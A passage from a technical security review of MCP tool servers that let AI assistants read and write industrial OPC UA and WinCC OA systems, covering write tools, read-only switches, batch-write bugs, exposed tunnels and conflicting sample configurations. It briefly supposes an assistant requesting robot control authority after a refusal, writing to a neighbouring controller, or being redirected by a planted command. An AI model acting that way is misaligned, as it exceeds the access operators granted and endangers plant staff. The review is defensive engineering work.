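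*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) sampled a broader set of client applications on GitHub. Yao and colleagues report that the study found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of them. They also cite Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that change outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

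Better client defaults would prevent most of these cases. Yao and colleagues calculate that the share of pairs without approval would fall to 5.4% if every client prompted unless a tool's hints marked it as safe. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose hints wrongly label them read-only or non-destructive. When the team included destructive tools that its search software had missed, the figure for all 41 clients and toolkits rose to at least 10.6%.

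The drawback is a large number of prompts. Among tools that the software wrongly classified as destructive, the share that would trigger a prompt in the 25 applications rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. An operator who has to approve that many harmless calls has a good reason to choose "always allow".

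## Two open-source OPC UA servers, without and with a read-only switch

Two open-source tool servers share the name opcua-mcp. One, a Python program by a developer who publishes as kukapay, handles the tank's `read_opcua_node` and `write_opcua_node` calls. *OPC-UA MCP Server*, by mwieczorkiewicz, documents the other, which is written in Go. Both let a model browse an OPC UA server, read its nodes and write to them. Only the Go program has a switch that removes the write tool, and the switch is off by default.

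### Five tools on an anonymous connection

kukapay's program is a single short file, which Glama reproduces in full. When it starts, it connects to the address in a setting called `OPCUA_SERVER_URL`, or to port 4840 on its own computer if nobody has filled that in. It has no setting for a user name, a password, a certificate or the encryption of messages. With a plain address it gets an anonymous session, and all its tools use that session until the program stops.

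Of the five tools, one reads a node, one reads several nodes, one lists the nodes under a given node, one writes to a node, and one writes to several. Every tool takes node addresses as free text, and the write tools accept any address the model supplies. The code contains no list of permitted nodes and no upper or lower limits. The tools also have no annotations, so a client can tell the read tools from the write tools only by their names and descriptions.

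The write tools can change only a node's current value. The program has no tool for calling methods, editing history or adding nodes. But the tools can also write text, such as the coating machine's "Apply Coating", so these limits are less restrictive than they seem.

kukapay advertises the program as a way for AI agents to monitor, analyse and control equipment, so the write tools are no secret. The difficulty comes when a plant installs it only for the monitoring. The program has no way to switch writing off, so the plant has to hide both write tools in the client or make the OPC UA server refuse writes from anonymous sessions.

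### How the write tool chooses a type

kukapay's single-write tool uses the node's current value to decide how to convert the model's text. If that value is a decimal number, the text becomes a decimal, and if it is a whole number, a whole number. Anything else stays as text. The tool then sends the result labelled with the node's own data type.

Booleans (true-or-false values) cause trouble because Python treats them as whole numbers. To switch a pump off, a model would naturally pass the text "false", which Python can't convert to a whole number.

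Glama also carries another revision of the file, in which the single-write tool turns every number into a decimal and gives no data type. According to documentation that ROS, a robotics software project, hosts for the OPC UA library, the library then guesses the type from the Python value. For a Python decimal, that means a 64-bit decimal, whatever the node holds. Here is what each revision sends in five cases:

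| Node holds | Model passes | Revision that uses the node's type | Revision that makes every number a decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.0 (64-bit decimal) | "60" | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 75 (whole number) | "60" | 60 | 60.0, the wrong type |
| 75 (whole number) | "60.5" | Nothing, returns an error | 60.5, the wrong type |
| true (Boolean) | "false" | Nothing, returns an error | Nothing, returns an error |
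| true (Boolean) | "0" | 0 labelled as a Boolean, which means false | 0.0, the wrong type |

An OPC UA server that checks types rejects a value of the wrong type. These failures are fairly harmless, since the plant stays as it was and the model gets an error message. The message about the pump reports an invalid whole number, which may lead a model to send 0 instead.

Values that convert without an error are more dangerous. "600" converts to either kind of number. For a decimal node, Python also accepts "inf" (infinity) and "nan" (not a number). Whether the heater acts on such a value depends on checks in the OPC UA server and the PLC.

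The tool reads the old value, 75, before it writes, but leaves it out of its reply. If nobody asked for the setpoint beforehand, the conversation contains no record of the value to restore.

### A batch that stops halfway

Some changes are safe only if several values change together. Suppose a gentler recipe for tank 3 lowers the temperature to 60 degrees, slows the stirrer from 80 to 40 and lengthens the holding time from 10 minutes to 30. The model can send all three values in one call to the batch-write tool:

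```json
{
  "name": "write_multiple_opcua_nodes",
  "arguments": {
    "nodes_to_write": [
      { "node_id": "ns=2;i=3", "value": 60 },
      { "node_id": "ns=2;i=7", "value": 40 },
      { "node_id": "ns=2;i=8", "value": 30 }
    ]
  }
}
```

A client that asks for approval would show the three values together, and one click would approve them all. In simplified form, the tool then runs this loop:

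```python
report = []
for node, value in batch:
    try:
        write(node, value)
        report.append((node, "Success"))
    except Exception as error:
        return f"Error at {node}: {error}"
return report
```

The `return` in the error branch ends the whole tool call, so the tool skips any remaining nodes. It also discards the report of the writes that succeeded, although the tool is documented as returning a status for each attempt.

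In this example the stirrer's speed is a whole number. The batch tool turns every number into a decimal in both revisions, so an OPC UA server that checks types refuses the second write. The result is this:

| Node | Before | Requested | After the call | In the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint | 75.0 | 60 | 60.0 | Nothing |
| Stirrer speed | 80 | 40 | 80 | An error |
| Holding time in minutes | 10.0 | 30 | 10.0 | Nothing |

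The tank is now cooling to 60 degrees with the holding time meant for 75, so the food may get too little heat. The reply mentions only the stirrer, so a model could easily tell the operator that the change had failed. The operator would then have no reason to think the temperature had changed. The only way to find out is to read all three nodes again.

Repeating the call doesn't help. It writes 60 to the setpoint a second time and stops at the stirrer again.

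A Boolean would stop the batch in the same way, because the tool turns true into 1.0. With an OPC UA server that is strict about types, the batch tool therefore handles little more than 64-bit decimals and text. One revision of the single-write tool would have set the stirrer's speed correctly, so a plant's staff could test single writes successfully and still have a batch write fail later.

A malformed address, by contrast, ends the call with the plant unchanged, because the tool interprets all the addresses before it writes anything. The error message then lists every node in the batch. If the message names only one node, the tool may already have written to the nodes before that one in the batch.

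When a read fails, the tool for reading several nodes, in the same file, puts the error message where the value would have been and continues with the next node. Doing the same in the batch-write tool would preserve the report, though the tank could still end up with only some of its new values. The batch-write tool's description refers to "a single request", but the code sends a separate write for each node. OPC UA's Write service can carry all three values in one request and return a status for each, but it doesn't undo successful writes when another one fails. If the values must change together or not at all, an engineer has to program that in the controller, for example as a method that loads the whole recipe.

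### A write tool with a read tool's description

Someone looking for an OPC UA tool server will probably see kukapay's README, the project's introductory file, before the code. Its feature list includes writing to several nodes, but its tool list describes the batch write tool as "Read the value of a specific OPC UA node." The browsing and multiple-read tools have the same description, so this looks like a copying error. The same mistake appears on Archestra's directory page, *OPC UA MCP Server*, and in the Conare and Glama directories.

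The model and anyone who opens the client's tool list get a correct description of kukapay's batch tool, unlike people who choose a server from a directory. In a Python tool server, this description can come from the docstring, a comment at the start of each function. kukapay's docstring correctly describes the batch tool as writing values to multiple nodes.

The person who chooses the server may also set up the tool filter. If they work from the README, they might block `write_opcua_node` but leave the batch tool available, which has access to all the same nodes. The README doesn't give the batch tool's real name. Enterprise DNA's *kukapay opcua mcp*, another directory page, omits the batch tool and lists `node_id`, an argument, as a tool. The page lists 26 GitHub stars for the project, so it may have few users.

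The earlier package, version 0.1.0 on PyPI, had only the two tools for reading and writing a single node. A filter had to block only the write tool, which the package's documentation described correctly. Like the later program, the package documented a single setting, the OPC UA server's address. MCP Market's directory entry for the two-tool version, *Opcua*, suggests using it for closed-loop control by AI agents, in which the model adjusts the process in response to the values it reads.

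With the earlier program's two tools, a model could write only to addresses that it guessed or got from the user or the prompt. The later program's browsing tool makes a model more likely to find, and perhaps write to, a node that nobody mentioned, though it doesn't expand the session's permissions.

### A switch that leaves out unclassified tools

mwieczorkiewicz's program has 18 tools, most of which read, browse or search. Only `opcua_write` changes a value in the plant. It writes to one node per call, so each write gets its own reply. The program checks that the value has the right type before sending it, but the README describes no limits on the range and no list of permitted nodes.

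Setting `MCP_READ_ONLY` to true disables `opcua_write` and three other tools, one that closes the connection and two that start and cancel subscriptions (standing requests for updates). The program leaves all four out of the tool list and rejects calls to them by name.

The switch works as an allowlist, so in read-only mode a tool added in a later release stays unavailable until the developer classifies it as read-only. If an update added a tool that calls methods, the switch would block it unless the developer misclassified it. Without the switch, a client that blocks only `opcua_write` would let the new tool through, and the assistant could start the plant's cleaning sequence.

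A second setting, `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS`, restores tools by name. The two settings combine as follows, according to mwieczorkiewicz:

| `MCP_READ_ONLY` | `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS` | Tools available | Can the model write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | 18 | Yes |
| Not set | `opcua_read` | 18 | Yes |
| true | Not set | 14 | No |
| true | `opcua_subscribe,opcua_unsubscribe` | 16 | No |
| true | `opcua_write` | 15 | Yes |
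| true | A misspelt name | None, the program stops at startup | No |

`MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS` has no effect on its own, though an installer could easily mistake it for a complete allowlist. An assistant could also still write with `MCP_READ_ONLY` set to true, because somebody restored `opcua_write` for a test and forgot about it, so anyone auditing the installation needs to check both settings.

The program stops if a tool name is misspelt, so that a typing error can't silently leave a tool disabled. The README describes no such check for the name of the switch, and someone who typed `MCP_READONLY` would probably get all 18 tools. By default, the program looks for a configuration file in the directory it runs from and runs without one if there is none. If the switch is in that file and someone starts the program from another directory, writing is available again. An environment variable also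 overrides the file.

Each of these mistakes leaves writes enabled, because that is the default. mwieczorkiewicz left the switch off by default so that existing installations would keep all their tools. The README's example command for running the program in a container sets the transport and the OPC UA server's address but not the switch, so an installer who copies it gets `opcua_write`.

The default login is anonymous and the default connection is unencrypted, as with kukapay's program. But this program also accepts a user name and password or a certificate, so the plant can give the assistant an observer login. The OPC UA server would then refuse a setpoint change even if a configuration mistake had restored the write tool. The OPC Foundation's *D.2 Read Only Interface* recommends an OPC UA server that can deny writes to all users and mark methods that write as not executable. This would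 work for a separate monitoring server, but operators couldn't use that server to change a setpoint.

mwieczorkiewicz also took care over lost connections. If the OPC UA server rejects a request because the session has ended, the program reconnects and repeats a read once. It does not repeat a write, and instead returns an error stating that the write was not applied. The model or the user can then decide whether to send it again.

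### The connect tool and the public tunnel

Read-only mode leaves `opcua_connect` available. When a client starts the program on its own computer, the program is not connected to the OPC UA server until the client calls this tool, so without it the assistant could not read anything.

The README documents no address or login argument for `opcua_connect`. It puts both in the configuration, and its changelog describes a tool that tests the existing connection and rebuilds it if it has failed. This suggests but doesn't prove that `opcua_connect` opens only the configured connection. An engineer can check for other arguments in the tool's input schema, which the client receives with the tool list. If the tool did accept an address, a planted command could direct the assistant to another machine, and if it accepted a login, the model could replace the observer's session with one that has more permissions.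 Read-only mode would still block `opcua_write` under a different login, so the main dangers would be readings from the wrong machine and credentials sent to it.

The quick start also raises the problem of who can reach the tool server. It starts a test OPC UA server, the tool server and a tunnel, which makes a service on a private computer reachable from the internet. The user then pastes the tunnel's public address, which ends in trycloudflare.com, into Claude's settings. According to Cloudflare's *Protect Quick Tunnels with email authentication*, anyone with such an address could reach the service behind it until Cloudflare added an optional e-mail check.

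The README's settings include no password or token for incoming requests, and the login in its configuration is for the OPC UA server. Without the e-mail check or some other protection, anyone who obtains the address can call the same tools as the user. The address is hard to guess, but it could leak through a screenshot or a chat message. While the address leads to the test server, a stranger could change only simulated values. But if someone gets the demonstration working and then replaces the test server's address with the plant's, a stranger could set the temperature of tank 3, provided the read-only switch is off and the login can write.

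Cloudflare's check sends a one-time code to a permitted e-mail address. This suits a person with a browser, but probably not an assistant that connects by itself. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes how to connect Anthropic to private tool servers through a tunnel to a proxy inside the customer's network. The proxy checks that each tool server's address is within an allowed range before it forwards a request. This limits who can reach the tool server, but `opcua_write` still works for anyone allowed to use the assistant.

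The changelog lists read-only mode under "Unreleased", so an installer has to build the program from recent source code to get it. On an older build, `MCP_READ_ONLY` would probably have no effect and produce no warning. Installing opcua-mcp from PyPI could cause the same problem, because that package is kukapay's server, which has the same name but no such setting. Before connecting the assistant to the plant, an installer can request the tool list and check that it contains 14 tools and no `opcua_write`. The installer can also call `opcua_write` by name against a test server to confirm that the program refuses the call.

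## The OPC Foundation's tool server and its default tool set

The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC UA standard, publishes its own tool server. Its start command is also `opcua-mcp`. The server is part of the Foundation's open-source OPC UA software for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp* documents version 2.0.0-preview.4, a preview release dated 2 September 2026.

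kukapay's program has five tools and mwieczorkiewicz's has 18. The Foundation instead turned the service calls in Part 4 of the standard into tools, so a model gets almost everything an ordinary OPC UA client can do. `MCP_READ_ONLY`, the switch in mwieczorkiewicz's program, is not among the documented settings.

The Foundation also runs a separate MCP server, which *Updates to online reference for humans and AI* (2026) introduces as a way for AI agents to search the OPC UA specifications. An engineer can use it to look up what a status code means without connecting the model to a plant.

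### Nine tools that make changes

A tool profile is a named set of tools that the installer selects when starting the server. The eight profiles are `core`, `services`, `administration`, `pubsub`, `diagnostics`, `robotics`, `vision` and `full`. An installer can combine them, as in `--profile vision,robotics`. Without the `--profile` option, the server uses `full`.

The OPC Foundation lists 43 tools by name in the groups that follow the standard:

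| Group | Number of tools | Tools that change values, history or nodes, or run methods |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | 3 | None |
| Attribute | 4 | `Write`, `HistoryUpdate` |
| View | 7 | None |
| Node management | 4 | `AddNodes`, `AddReferences`, `DeleteNodes`, `DeleteReferences` |
| Method | 1 | `Call` |
| Subscription | 7 | None |
| Monitored item | 5 | None |
| Discovery | 5 | None |
| Convenience | 7 | `WriteValue`, `CallMethod` |

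The `full` profile also has robotics and vision tools, which the count leaves out.

An installer who filters tools by name can easily miss two of the nine. `WriteValue` and `CallMethod` are convenience versions of `Write` and `Call`, so if the filter blocks only the names from the standard, `WriteValue` can still set the tank's temperature and `CallMethod` can still start its cleaning sequence. Some other tools sound like writes but are harmless. `CreateSubscription` only arranges for the session to receive updates, and `RegisterNodes` lets a client prepare for repeated access to the same nodes.

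With an allowlist in the client, users don't have to find every write tool to block them all. For browsing and reading, the list should need only `Connect`, `Disconnect`, `GetConnectionStatus`, `BrowseAll`, `ReadNode`, `ReadValue`, `ReadValues` and `HistoryRead`.

### Which profiles can write

The Foundation's package page itemises only `full` and refers to the project's full documentation for the tools in each of the others. The descriptions of the component packages still show what several of the smaller profiles are for:

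| Profile | Purpose | Can it change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| `full` | All the standard's service groups, robotics and vision | Yes |
| `robotics` | Sending jobs to robots, pausing and cancelling them | Yes |
| `pubsub` | Controlling publishers and subscribers, invoking actions | Yes |
| `diagnostics` | Recording network traffic, and decoding or replaying it | Yes, if someone enables replay |
| `vision` | Taking images, recognising objects, sending feedback | Feedback to the vision system, at least |
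| `services` | OPC UA services, judging by its name | Probably, because those include Write and Call |
| `administration` | Configuration and certificates, judging by its name | Probably |
| `core` | Not itemised | Uncertain |

The package page doesn't describe any of the eight profiles as read-only. The `core` profile may not be a safe minimum, because the component package called Core contains the tools for all the Part 4 services. An installer can check which tools each profile exposes in a particular version by starting the server with that profile on a test machine and requesting the tool list.

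An observer login doesn't restrict the actions an assistant can send through the `pubsub` profile. The OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.PubSub* offers tools that control running publishers and subscribers and invoke actions. The login's permissions apply to a session, but programs in this part of OPC UA exchange messages over the network or through a message broker without opening a session on the receiving device. The plant therefore has to restrict these actions through the security settings for the messages.

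The server registers its decode and replay tools only if someone enables them in the configuration or through an environment variable. According to the OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.Diagnostics*, these tools disclose the keys that protect a connection and can send captured traffic again. The same setting controls the decoding tool in *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.PubSub.Diagnostics*.

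It makes sense to treat these tools more strictly than `Write`, because an OPC UA server checks the permissions of a session that writes, whereas a leaked key could expose another user's traffic. But the project could also leave out `Write`, `Call` and `DeleteNodes` until an installer asks for them, as it already does with these tools.

The package page doesn't mention annotations, so an installer has to look for them in the tool list. They matter more on a server this large because, without them, a client that follows MCP's defaults treats all 43 tools as potentially destructive. If annotations are present, the installer should check that `readOnlyHint` is false on all nine tools that make changes.

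The server normally communicates with a client on the same computer. For remote clients, the OPC Foundation gives this command:

```
opcua-mcp --transport http --port 5100
```

The command includes no password, token or certificate, and the page describes no login for incoming requests. Unless the full documentation describes one and the installer sets it up, protection depends on the firewall or on a gateway that checks callers.

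An installer should also test whether callers share a connection to the plant. If an engineer connects to the tank through the HTTP server and an analyst on another computer can then write to it without logging in, the analyst is using the engineer's session.

### Starting the server to browse a tank

Suppose an analyst wants a list of the nodes on tank 3. She adds `opcua-mcp` to her client with no options and asks the assistant to connect to the tank's OPC UA server and show her what is there. The model needs two tools for this, `Connect` and `BrowseAll`. It has been given all of `full`, and these are some of the other calls it could make:

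| Call | Example | When the tank's OPC UA server can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `Write`, `WriteValue` | Set the temperature to 600 degrees | The node isn't writable, the session lacks permission, or the value exceeds a limit in the server |
| `Call`, `CallMethod` | Start the cleaning sequence | The method isn't executable, or the session lacks permission |
| `HistoryUpdate` | Delete last night's readings | The session lacks permission, or the server doesn't support deleting history |
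| `AddNodes`, `DeleteNodes` | Remove the node for an alarm limit | The session lacks permission, or the server doesn't support changes to its nodes |
| `AddReferences`, `DeleteReferences` | Remove the link between the tank and its setpoint | The same |
| `Connect` | Open a session on another controller | Never, because the request doesn't go to the tank's server |

Some of these calls would fail even with an administrator's login. The OPC Foundation defines inserting, updating, replacing and deleting historical data as separate server features, so a server that stores readings may have no way to delete them. A small server on a PLC may keep no history.

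The login determines what happens to the remaining calls. With an observer login that follows the Foundation's suggested permissions, the tank's server refuses all nine tools. With an engineer's login, the setpoint change and the cleaning sequence would probably go through. The analyst sees the same tool list in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether the server will refuse her calls.

`Connect` also makes the login a less dependable safeguard. The start command contains neither an address nor a login, so these presumably come from the model's call or a configuration file. If the model supplies them, the password appears in the conversation, as it did in Hofmann and colleagues' system, and nothing forces the model to use the observer's login every time.

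The discovery tools extend the problem to other servers. `FindServers` and `FindServersOnNetwork` look for other OPC UA servers, and `GetEndpoints` retrieves a server's connection addresses and the kinds of login it accepts. A model that can't find the tank's alarm settings might reasonably search a neighbouring controller for them. If that controller lets anonymous sessions write, the model can write to it, even though the tank's own server was set up correctly. A firewall that lets the analyst's computer reach only the tank's server would prevent this.

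### Asking for control of a robot

The robotics tools work with Robot Intent controllers, which accept a robot's jobs as "intents". The OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.Robotics* has a separate tool for submitting each kind of intent. Other tools read the controller's state, manage missions, and pause, resume, cancel or retry work. Another requests authority, the right to control the robot.

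Suppose a robot beside tank 3 puts jars on a belt, and an operator is moving the robot from a handheld panel. The assistant submits a job to pick up a jar. If the controller rejects the job because the assistant doesn't have authority, the tool returns the controller's exact failure code and message. The tool does not request authority for the assistant or resubmit the job.

Software written for convenience might respond to the refusal by taking control and resending the job, and the operator would see the arm move after what looked like a single request. With the Foundation's tools, taking control is a separate call. A client that asks for approval can show that call to the user, and a plant can leave the authority tool out of the allowlist.

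This helps only if someone does one of those things. The model receives the refusal, and the authority and retry tools are in the same list. To finish its task, it may well call them next, and under "always allow" no person would see the request first. The controller then grants or refuses authority, and the tool server does not override that decision.

A filter that works by tool name must either allow all method calls made through `CallMethod` or block them all, as with any general method-call tool. If each kind of intent has its own tool, the filter can allow picking and block other movements.

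In the `full` profile, however, the model has both. If the robot's controller also offers its functions as ordinary OPC UA methods, a filter on the robotics tools would not stop the model from calling them through `CallMethod`. The authority check should still apply if the controller makes it for every caller.

The tools that wait for a robot to finish an operation or a mission have a time limit, so a wait can end before the robot has finished. If a model treats the end of the wait as the end of the movement, it could tell the operator that the robot is safe to approach while it is still moving.

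Another tool, `robotics_vision_pick`, uses a camera to guide the robot to an object, so a detection error could make the robot move incorrectly. The OPC Foundation describes the tool's vision model as a working group's draft with provisional node addresses.

### A developer's tool with the Foundation's name

Much of this suits the people for whom the Foundation seems to have built the tool server. A developer writing an OPC UA server has to test whether it deletes history correctly and refuses to delete a node without permission, which a read-only tool server couldn't do. The project's introduction also openly advertises reading, writing and method calls on any OPC UA server.

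Few people appear to use it so far. The package page shows 36 downloads for preview.4, 68 for preview.3 and 61 for preview.2. NuGet, the public directory for .NET packages, listed no other package that used the robotics, PubSub or diagnostics components as of their August versions, but it can't count private software.

The default still matters because the OPC Foundation publishes it, and an integrator could easily take the tool server's settings as the recommended way to connect a model to a plant. In the project's introduction, the Foundation lists the tool server under "Reference applications", alongside an OPC UA server that has passed certification, though the certification doesn't cover the tool server. The Foundation also suggests an Observer role for people who only monitor equipment, but its tool server has no documented equivalent.

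Companies can also build the tools into their own products. Here the risk is a little different, because the Foundation's code examples don't rely on the `full` default. Each one names a profile:

```csharp
.WithOpcUaCoreTools(McpToolProfile.Services)
```

A developer who copies this line gets a smaller set of tools, though probably one that includes writing. If a developer adds the robotics package but names a profile without robotics, the package adds no tools and causes no error, so the model has too few tools. Forgetting `--profile` on the command line gives the model too many.

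An update can add tools to the server even when the user runs the same command. The OPC Foundation's suggested command for running the server without installing it ends in `2.0.0-preview.*`, where the asterisk stands for any preview number. The public package for preview.3 lacked the vision tools, which the Foundation planned to add in a later preview. After that release, someone who runs the same command with the default profile could let the assistant operate a camera without knowing it. A plant can prevent this by naming an exact version and checking the tool list for changes before each update.

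## The WinCC OA server and its read-only configuration

A tool server can also run inside a plant's SCADA system and use the same connections as the operators' screens. WinCC OA is a SCADA system made by ETM professional control, an Austrian company that Siemens has owned since 2007. According to ETM professional control's *Our Company*, its main markets include traffic, water, energy, and oil and gas. The physics laboratory CERN chose the system in 2000, under its earlier name, PVSS. (Siemens has other products called WinCC, which have separate tool servers.)

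ETM publishes an open-source MCP server for WinCC OA through npm, the public directory for JavaScript packages. The `TOOLS` setting determines whether the model can write, and the server has no separate read-only switch. ETM's sample values for `TOOLS` have changed from version to version.

### Writing through the operators' connection

WinCC OA consists of separate processes called managers, and ETM's tool server runs as one of them. The server's tools work on datapoints, which are WinCC OA's counterpart to OPC UA nodes. If tank 3's temperature setpoint is a datapoint that WinCC OA sends to the PLC, a tool that changes the datapoint also changes the tank's temperature.

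An observer login on the PLC is impractical as a safeguard because the PLC receives the assistant's write through WinCC OA's own connection. If the plant made that connection read-only, operators could no longer change the setpoint from their screens. The restriction therefore has to be in WinCC OA or in the tool server. ETM's minimal configuration contains an access token, a choice of industry and the list of tools, but no WinCC OA user name or role. The list of tools is the only one of these settings that separates reading from writing.

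The industry setting can be "default", "oil" or "transport", and it selects the guidance given to the model. A plant can also add its own rules, but these are only instructions, and every write tool on the list remains available.

### One list of tools

`TOOLS` is a line in the `.env` configuration file. Each entry names a category and an item in it, such as `datapoints/dp_basic` for basic access to datapoints or `datapoints/dp_set` for changing their values. ETM calls this dynamic loading, which suggests that the server loads only the listed items. If so, a call to an unlisted tool should fail, as it does in mwieczorkiewicz's read-only mode.

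The README in WinCC OA's repository, as it stood in May 2026, lists 20 entries to leave out if the assistant should not change the SCADA system. The right-hand column shows what they could mean for the tank, judging by ETM's short descriptions:

| Entries to leave out | Possible change |
|---|---|
| `dp_set` | Lower the setpoint |
| `dp_create`, `dp_type_create` | Add a datapoint or a new type of datapoint |
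| `alarm_set`, `alarm_delete` | Move or remove the high-temperature alarm |
| `archive_set`, `archive_delete` | Stop storing the temperature |
| `common_set`, `common_delete` | Label a Celsius reading as Fahrenheit |
| `pv_range_set`, `pv_range_delete` | Widen or remove the range of valid values |
| `manager_control`, `manager_add`, `manager_remove`, `manager_properties` | Stop a process that WinCC OA needs |
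| `dashboard`, `widget` | Change what a dashboard shows |
| `opcua_connection`, `opcua_address` | Change how WinCC OA connects to the PLC |
| `mqtt_connection` | Connect to a broker for MQTT, a messaging protocol |

Some tools are more dangerous together than alone. If the plant relies on a datapoint's valid range to reject a setpoint of 600 degrees, an assistant with both `dp_set` and `pv_range_set` could raise the limit and then write the value.

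`TOOLS` is an allowlist, so existing installations shouldn't have gained any tools when ETM added MQTT. But ETM calls the entries tool categories, so one entry may cover several tools, and an update could add a tool to an entry that the plant already allows.

ETM allows the icon tools in a read-only configuration because they don't change SCADA data. They do create and delete image files, so an assistant with "read-only" access can still change files on the server's disk.

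### One token for every client

A client must send the token set in `MCP_API_TOKEN` with its requests. The token can be any text, and ETM suggests several commands that generate a long random one. The user then copies the token into the client's configuration file.

The token doesn't identify the person using the client and has no scopes, so the analyst and the operator get the same tools. To give write tools only to the operator, a plant could probably run two copies of the tool server, each with its own token and `TOOLS` line.

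The sample file contains the placeholder token `your-secure-token-here`. A user could leave it unchanged and copy it into the client. Unless the server rejects the placeholder, the installation would then work with a token that anyone can read on the internet.

ETM's earlier instructions only covered connecting to a tool server on the client's own computer. The May 2026 README adds a command for connecting to a server on another machine, using an `http://` address and the `--allow-http` option. The token then crosses the network unencrypted. Anyone who captures it can make the same calls as the operator, so an encrypted connection matters most where `TOOLS` includes tools that can write.

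### How the sample configuration changed

ETM professional control has warned about write access since at least version 1.2.0 of its *WinCC OA MCP Server*. In that version's README, ETM cautions that changes directly affect the connected industrial processes, advises leaving out `dp_set` and `dp_create`, and gives a read-only example with two entries. Yet the sample configuration further down the same page includes `dp_set`, so an installer who followed the steps in order and copied the sample would have given the assistant one of the tools ETM advised leaving out.

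By version 1.3.1, ETM professional control had extended the warning to cover the system's configuration as well as datapoint values, and the list of entries to leave out had grown from two to 19. The sample still included `dp_set`. It also contained a line for read-only monitoring, but the line was commented out with a `#`, so the program ignored it.

Some time after version 1.3.1, and no later than May 2026, ETM removed the `#` and marked a longer read-only line as the default. The table shows the active lines, without the category names:

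| Sample | Entries | On the May 2026 list to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.2.0 | `dp_basic`, `dp_set`, `dp_types` | `dp_set` |
| Version 1.3.1 | `dp_basic`, `dp_set`, `opcua_connection`, `dashboard`, `manager_list` | `dp_set`, `opcua_connection`, `dashboard` |
| May 2026, first line | The same five and `mqtt_connection` | `dp_set`, `opcua_connection`, `dashboard`, `mqtt_connection` |
| May 2026, second line | `dp_basic`, `dp_types`, `archive_query`, `common_query`, `pv_range_query`, `manager_list` | None |

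With the second line in effect, the assistant can look up tank 3's temperature, its stored values and its valid range, which is enough to explain why the tank is warm. But it can't do everything ETM advertises. All three READMEs suggest asking the assistant to set pump P-101 to 50%, which should fail under the read-only line. A new user who tries this may conclude that something is broken and add `dp_set` to get the demonstration working, which would give the assistant write access.

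The new sample changes little for older installations, because each has its own `.env` file, which a package update would normally not overwrite. A plant that copied the sample from version 1.2.0 probably still has `dp_set`, even if it runs the newest software.

### Two active lines

ETM added the read-only default without turning the writing line into a comment. In shortened form, the May 2026 sample looks like this:

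```env
# Full feature set
TOOLS=datapoints/dp_basic,datapoints/dp_set,...
# Default: Read-only monitoring (safe starting point)
TOOLS=datapoints/dp_basic,datapoints/dp_types,...
```

The file gives this setting two values, so the result depends on which one the server keeps. JavaScript programs usually read such files with the dotenv library, which keeps the last value. If ETM's server uses dotenv, the read-only line takes effect and the assistant can't write. A loader that kept the first value would enable `dp_set`. The README doesn't specify which value the server uses. A comment marks the second line as the default, but the first line looks just as active.

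Even if the last line takes effect, the safe result depends on the order of the lines. Someone tidying the file might delete the second line as a duplicate or move it above the first, which would let the assistant write. An auditor who searches the file for `dp_set` would find it on an active line and could wrongly conclude that the assistant can write.

The sample's labels are also unreliable. A commented-out line further down is described as including all write operations, but it contains only three of the 20 entries that ETM advises leaving out. An engineer who enabled that line for a test would find no tool for changing alarms, and might then add the missing entries one at a time.

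Installers don't necessarily get either line, because ETM tells them to copy a template, `.env.example`, to `.env` and edit it. The template's own `TOOLS` line applies until someone changes it. The safest course is to leave exactly one `TOOLS` line in the file, restart the tool server and request the tool list. If the list contains a tool for setting datapoints, the server has loaded a `TOOLS` line that allows writing.

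### An OPC UA connection in a read-only list

The May 2026 README for the WinCC OA server has a warning to leave out `opcua/opcua_connection` to prevent writes, but its example of a read-only configuration a few lines below includes that entry. Version 1.3.1 has the same contradiction. The later sample file omits the entry from the line marked as the default, so the same README gives two different read-only lists.

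ETM describes the OPC UA tools with the phrase "Connect to OPC UA servers and browse address spaces". Browsing only reads, but setting up a new connection would require a tool to add to the plant's configuration. WinCC OA's *OPC UA* says that an internal datapoint has to exist for each OPC UA server the system connects to, and WinCC OA's *OPC Unified Architecture (OPC UA)* says that this datapoint stores the connection's parameters. The addition could remain after the conversation ends.

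The list of entries to leave out is therefore probably right, and the example is probably wrong. The damage this entry could allow depends on whether the tool can change existing connections or only add new ones. A new connection to a neighbouring controller wouldn't move any equipment by itself. To write through it, the assistant would probably also need `opcua_address` to link a datapoint to a node and `dp_set` to change the value, and the example includes neither. If the tool can change an existing connection, the assistant could cut WinCC OA off from tank 3, and the operators' screens would lose the temperature too, without anyone sending a command to the PLC.

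An advisory deployment loses little by leaving the entry out. WinCC OA already has the tank's temperature as a datapoint, and `dp_basic` is enough to read it. An engineer can connect a new controller in WinCC OA's own configuration panel.

### The VS Code extension

Richard Janisch, a developer of open-source tools for WinCC OA, has written an extension for the code editor VS Code that installs ETM's tool server and sets up GitHub Copilot, the editor's AI assistant, to call the server's tools. Janisch labels the extension experimental. winccoa-tools-pack's *WinCC OA Open Source Showcase* lists 261 downloads for it.

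The extension's documentation, which Glama's *WinCC OA MCP Server* reproduces, presents it mainly as a way to look things up. The stated goals are to search datapoints, read their values and types, check on managers, analyse a project's structure and run scripts. None of them mentions setting a value. But the configuration for manual installation includes both `dp_create` and `dp_set`, and Glama lists the same values as the defaults:

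| Setting | Documented default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `TOOLS` | `dp_basic`, `dp_create`, `dp_set`, `manager_list`, `archive_query` | The model can create and change datapoints |
| `MCP_HTTP_HOST` | `0.0.0.0` | The server accepts connections on every network interface |
| `MCP_HTTP_PORT` | 3001 | Clients connect to this port |
| `MCP_AUTH_TYPE` | `bearer` | Each client must send the token |
| `MCP_CORS_ORIGINS` | `*` | A browser lets web pages from any site read the server's replies |
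| `RATE_LIMIT_ENABLED` | true | The server limits how often clients can call it |

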